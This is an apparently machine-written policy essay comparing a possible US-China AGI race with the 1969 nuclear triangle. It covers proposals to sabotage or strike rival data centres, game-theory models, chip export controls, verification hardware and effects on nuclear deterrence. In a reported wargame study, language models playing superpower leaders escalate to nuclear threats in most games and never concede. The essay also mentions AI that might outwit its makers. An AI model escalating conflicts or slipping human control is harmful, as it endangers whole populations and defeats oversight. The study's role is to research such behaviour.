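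### What the CNAS report proposes

In late August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published Jacob Stokes's report *Superpowers and AGI*, which the press soon associated with bombing China. The report assumes for the sake of argument that AGI exists or is imminent. Stokes doubts that AGI would automatically make a state dominant, because the state would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence.

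The summary makes nine recommendations, two of which deal with a Chinese lead. One is that the United States run a scenario exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The other is that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. None of the nine calls for a military strike.

According to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, Stokes told an online event on 4 September that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should work out what intelligence they would need to decide whether extreme measures were necessary. These ranged from diplomacy and cyber operations to strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI. Stokes admitted that a strike could lead to all-out war. So Stokes wants Washington to be ready to decide about strikes, but stops short of recommending them. Strikes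 still made the headlines, as in Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026), and the arms analyst William Hartung called the idea extremely reckless.

Talk of attacking a rival's AI programme can have effects before anyone acts on it. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper Global Times, wrote that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific region and against the American mainland. Premier Zhou Enlai gave Kosygin much the same warning about China's nuclear bases in 1969, but Hu is only a commentator.

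CNAS divides the race into four phases, from both states pursuing AGI to both having it, with the same two states in each. Its recommendations include talks with allies about AI. But many American bases in the region are in Japan and South Korea, so Hu's retaliation could hit allies that never agreed to a strike.

Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, reports that Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Iran was not trying to stop an AI project, so the attack is poor evidence about mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). It does show that an attack on a company's data centres can hit a country other than the company's own.

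### Games with two players

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the race between the United States and China. The first version is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. Invented numbers illustrate the logic, with the American result first in each pair.

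| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by holding back. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by holding back. Sabotage is better either way, and the same is true for China, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by holding back. Root finds that powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a first strike all make matters worse. Shared dangers, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it, can create conditions for cooperation.

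Root's game has two players, and adding a third can reverse the result. Suppose each act of sabotage gives a third power an opening that lowers the saboteur's score by 2 points. The saboteur then gets 2 points instead of 4 if its rival holds back, and −1 instead of 1 if its rival also sabotages. Holding back is now better in both cases. If the third power would help with the sabotage instead, the incentive to sabotage grows.

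In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used language models instead of equations. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers loosely based on those of the Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one.

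In 95 per cent of the games, both sides at least threatened or prepared to use nuclear weapons. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and no player made a concession, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline, and it became far more willing to escalate when time was running out. This result is the most relevant to AI because a government might believe it had only weeks before a rival pulled permanently ahead. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios and so could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. Language models are also not governments, and newer models may play differently.

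Payne's games provide little evidence about a third power. Some scenarios mention allies that might defect if a leader backs down, but nobody plays those allies. The target therefore cannot look for a partner the way China did after 1969, and nobody can warn it. Every game also ended with a winner, so one side's loss was the other's gain, whereas both could lose if a third power were present.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 151 multiple-choice scenarios to eight language models and collected about 380,000 answers. In 25 of the scenarios, a state must decide how strongly to intervene against another state's nuclear programme, much as Moscow did in 1969. The models differed little on this question. Only five of the 28 pairs gave clearly different answers, compared with 27 pairs when the question was how far to escalate a crisis.

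The answers were not very stable, however. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. They deliberately left out alliances so that they could put different countries into the same situation, and no scenario has more than two states. This is a sensible way to isolate one country's effect on the answers, but it excludes any reaction from a third power.

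In a related exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played the American president's senior security advisers responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was responsible, because the international response would depend on it. The same would be true after an act of sabotage that any of several AI powers could have committed.

### What a third AI power might do

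Suppose powers A, B and C are racing towards the same capability. If B sabotages A's programme and sets it back by a year, and A retaliates in kind, C could gain on both without doing anything.

| Months until each power gets there | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sabotage | 12 | 18 | 21 |
| After B sabotages A | 24 | 18 | 21 |
| After A retaliates against B | 24 | 30 | 21 |

C started last but finishes first, much as the worst shot in a three-way duel can be the most likely to survive. B should therefore consider how C might benefit before it sabotages A. But the result depends on C having its own chips and research. If C mostly copies A's models or buys from the same chip factories, the sabotage will slow C as well.

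C could also join in. If two lagging powers each had a 40 per cent chance of sabotaging the leader, and acted independently, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.6², or 64 per cent. In practice, each would have some reason to let the other take the risk, which would lower both chances.

Or C could warn A, perhaps in return for access to its technology. Beijing began preparing for war as soon as the CIA's director confirmed the Soviet soundings in 1969. A warning would help A more against hacking than against missiles, because A could fix the weakness that B planned to exploit.

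A third power can help an attacker by promising to stay neutral. If the attacker asks beforehand and gets that promise, it has one less enemy to fear and can tell its target so. This is why Kissinger did not want Moscow to give the impression that it was consulting Washington about China.

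## How several AI powers would differ from three nuclear powers

The members of an AI rivalry are less obvious than those of the strategic triangle were in 1969. The United States and China clearly belong, but whether any third country does depends on how close to the AI frontier a country has to be and whether other kinds of power count.

### Who the AI powers are

Chinese models are a few months behind American ones on public tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, took to match the scores of the best proprietary models. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models generally lag by about 4.4 months,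 based on the length of the tasks they can complete. Neither figure is exactly the gap between the two countries, because American companies have stronger unreleased models.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *Our latest work*, a list of publications by the research group Epoch AI.

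No third country clearly has a company at the frontier. Google DeepMind is based in London, but an American company owns it. According to Mozilla, a public consortium in Switzerland has trained a national model on public supercomputers. This shows that a small state can build its own model, but not that it can keep up with the leaders.

Some other states could still hold back the United States and China. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, a Dutch company makes the machines that print them, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. Russia has no leading AI company but could destroy either country with nuclear weapons. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) describes today's nuclear order as tripolar, whereas AI has only two leading powers.

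A new pivot is unlikely for now. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea all rely on American protection, so they cannot easily bargain with Beijing as Washington once bargained with both Communist powers.

### What a rival can see

Cold War analysts could photograph missile sites and count divisions, and a nuclear test was very hard to hide. American aircraft detected the first Soviet test in 1949 by catching radioactive particles on paper filters, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point. Even then, some officials in Washington did not want to believe that the Soviets had tested a bomb. The essay predicts that there will be no equivalent of those filters for detecting the first superintelligent system.

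Data centres are easy to see, but it is hard to tell from outside what their chips are being used for. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site draws 170 megawatts and has computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch based this on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company statements and data on chips. The same evidence cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

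Even inspectors invited into an AI company struggle to measure its progress. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the outside evaluator METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A foreign intelligence agency would probably do worse unless it stole the data.

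Governments act on what they believe about a rival, even when they are wrong. In October 1969 Lin Biao put China's missiles on alert against an attack that was not coming. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), two contributors disagree about whether a faster AI race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks that the uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. A fast race also gives companies a reason to be secretive, and the METR assessment is an example. Anthropic withheld the evidence so as not to help other developers go faster, which counts somewhat against Kreps.

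### How fast a lead can change

China tested its first bomb in 1964 and had a missile that could reach the continental United States in 1981, so the Americans had 17 years to adjust. AI moves much faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a September 2026 summary of Epoch AI research, Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about 47 per cent each quarter. At that rate, the cost after a year is about 8 per cent of what it was. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another could do so for four hundredths of a cent. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

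Falling costs help a lagging country match what the leaders could do last year, but whether it is catching up depends on who benefits when AI speeds up AI research. According to Lorica, METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance.

Suppose two powers each improve by one step a month, and the follower is three steps behind. Then the pace changes for a year.

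| Pace during the year | Lead at the end | Time since the leader was at the follower's level | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both still make one step a month | 3 steps | 3 months | 3 months |
| Both make two steps a month | 3 steps | 1.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Only the leader makes two steps a month | 15 steps | 7.5 months | 15 months |

Raschka's figure of 93 days is a backward-looking measure, like those in the third column. In the last row, that kind of measure gives only half the time the follower would need. A government that relied on it could believe it was fairly close when it was falling badly behind, and then panic when it found out.

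Promises are also harder to believe when the lead in AI can change quickly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A state may no longer have reason to keep a promise once the balance of power has shifted, and leaders and their aims change too. Beijing had this problem with Nixon, who privately offered to recognize it early in his second term but resigned without doing so.

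### Copying a capability and surviving an attack

When Moscow withdrew its promise of a prototype bomb in 1959, China had to finish the work itself. By contrast, a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, cannot take them back. A spy who steals the weights and has the chips to run them gets a model that works as well as the original. A stolen bomb design was less useful, because its new owner still needed plants to enrich uranium or produce plutonium.

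Because AI models are easy to copy, a weaker state needs a patron less, and a disarming strike could achieve less. Bombing a data centre would destroy its chips and interrupt any training run, but copies of the finished model could survive on ordinary storage devices elsewhere.

A surviving copy of an AI model would still deter an attacker less than a surviving missile would. Minimum deterrence works because even one nuclear weapon can destroy a city, however many the other side has. The value of an AI model depends much more on what the rival has. A hundred copies of last year's model might do no serious damage to a country defending its networks with this year's model. The copies would let a state rebuild, which reduces what an attacker can gain, but the state could not be sure of punishing the attacker.

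The United States, China and Russia can make such a threat because they have nuclear weapons. An AI power without nuclear weapons would have to rely on an ally's, or on weaker forms of retaliation such as hacking or cutting off supplies.

### Companies as the builders

Governments owned the weapons in 1969, so Nixon could order a nuclear alert himself. Private companies build the leading AI systems today, and they have their own reasons to race, publish or sell abroad. A president who promised Beijing that the US would slow AI development would need several competing companies to comply.

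Patell and Guest think private development of AI matters less than it seems, since the American government can buy what the companies make. It has already awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Rivals may also believe the companies and the government are more closely connected than they are. Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program as evidence of American state power.

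That perception is a new danger for deterrence. A company could alarm a foreign army by announcing a product that its own government had barely examined, whereas the Soviet hints of an attack in 1969 came from people Moscow controlled.

### Chips as leverage

By 1969 Moscow no longer supplied China's nuclear programme, so it could threaten to bomb the programme but not to cut off its supplies.

Washington can threaten to deprive China's AI industry of computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips need) as Huawei, and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these advantages would leave Huawei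 producing about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would still reach only about 11 per cent.

China has found ways around the controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, without importing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this remote use. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to chips abroad entirely, according to unnamed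 sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Washington can use chips to put pressure on China without attacking anything, an option neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had in 1969. This leverage may be limited, since China still built its bomb after the Soviet Union ended its nuclear aid. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Greater American pressure also gives China more reason to build an industry that does not need American chips.

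The leverage also depends on third countries. Malaysia has to police its ports, and every country that hosts data centres must choose whose customers to serve. Taiwan's position has changed most. In 1971 Kissinger could offer to withdraw American troops from the island in a bargain. American AI companies now need its factories, so a war over Taiwan would cut off chips to the United States as well as to China, the target of American chip controls.

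### The shared danger of losing control

The essay from the Modern War Institute points out that nuclear security is mainly about controlling people, whereas AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers. The closest Cold War match is the fear that a missile, which has no aims of its own, would be launched by accident. The United States and the Soviet Union addressed that fear in a 1971 agreement.

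A danger that threatens everyone can change the incentives to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, present the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Two powers get 3 points each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

Now add an invented risk. Suppose one racing power creates a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing, and two racing powers create a 50 per cent chance. Racing alone is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, which is less than the 3 points from mutual restraint. Racing together is worth 1, which is still better than being left behind with nothing. Each power should therefore hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is better when

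3*q* > 2.8*q* + (1 − *q*),

which means that *q* has to be above about 83 per cent. With three powers, a single racer could be enough to spoil restraint. If the two rivals decide independently, each has to be about 91 per cent likely to hold back, because 0.91² is about 0.83. A third AI power would make cooperation harder even if nobody wanted a disaster.

Washington and Beijing have begun to talk about such risks. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed the subject in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China, in its account, called for AI to stay "always under human control".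 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America (2026).

These understandings are even looser than the 1973 agreement, which was at least written down. Checking a stricter agreement would require access to something both sides could count. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a second processor on each AI chip that could prove what the chip had been used for. Inspectors would test a random sample. If they tested one chip in 1,000, they would have about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 bad chips, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.63.

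If two rival blocs did not trust each other's processors, each chip could carry one processor from each bloc and shut down if the processors disagreed. Aarne and Petrie note that other countries could trust such a chip only if they believed that the two blocs would not collude. In 1973, Beijing likewise doubted American and Soviet promises because it feared that the two powers would collude.

### What AI could do to nuclear deterrence

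AI powers would add a new rivalry to a world that already has nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, therefore argue that the main question is whether AI breaks nuclear deterrence. If deterrence holds, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world, because it could not safely invade a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. The loser would still have less influence abroad. Nuclear weapons did not let the United States stop the invasion of Ukraine, and a country with far better AI could win many such wars.

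AI might weaken deterrence by making missiles and submarines easier to find. If better sensors cut each missile's chance of surviving an attack from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one of 300 Chinese missiles survives would fall from about 95 per cent to about 26 per cent. But AI can also help a country hide its weapons. The Modern War Institute's essay describes underwater drones that could imitate a missile submarine, and fake images fed into an enemy's satellite data.

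James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI could make a disarming strike reliable. The attacker would have to overcome decoys, random movements and isolated command systems all at once, without having tested the whole plan. His argument is persuasive. Soviet planners faced a similar problem in 1973, when they probably did not think they had found all of China's weapons. But Karl Mueller adds in the same volume that a state might attack because it wrongly feared that its rival would soon be able to disarm it.

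A frightened state could also make its own weapons more dangerous. Goldstein and Salib worry that governments would let more people order a launch, or would build systems that fire automatically if an attack kills the leadership. Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system for passing on launch authority if a strike cuts off the leadership. The United States and China have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but Russia has been less clear. A race between American and Chinese companies could therefore increase the risk of a Russian launch, even if Russia took no part.

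### Two powers, three powers or neither

There is a strong case that today's contest to build the most capable AI systems is bipolar. Only American and Chinese companies are close to the frontier, and their governments have discussed AI in bilateral talks. A country several years behind would gain little if the two leaders sabotaged each other, because it still would not overtake them.

In 1969 China's nuclear arsenal was tiny beside the American and Soviet ones, so the triangle was also bipolar if judged by arsenals alone. The two larger powers still had to consider China because of its army, its position and the few weapons it might get through. Russia matters for a similar reason today, since neither the United States nor China could attack the other's data centres without considering how Russia would respond.

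Neither model accounts for people and groups outside governments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. Fearon worries less about war between great powers than about individuals using AI to make biological or chemical weapons. Deterrence works poorly against an attacker nobody can identify. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection, propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would set standards to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. In such a cartel, a large company could matter more than most countries.

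| Question | Who matters most | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can build the most capable AI? | The United States and China, through their companies | Two powers |
| Who could turn an attack on data centres into a nuclear war? | The United States, Russia and China | Three powers |
| Who can cut off advanced chips? | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan | Neither; most are American partners |
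| Who can misuse a capable open model? | Almost anyone with suitable hardware | Neither |

The history of the strategic triangle is therefore a better guide to the use of force than to the AI race, which more closely resembles earlier two-way rivalries. The number of leading AI powers could also fall to one. If the November chip rule slows Chinese companies as much as Moonshot expects, while AI keeps speeding up American research, the United States could be the only country at the frontier. That would look more like the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 than like the strategic triangle.
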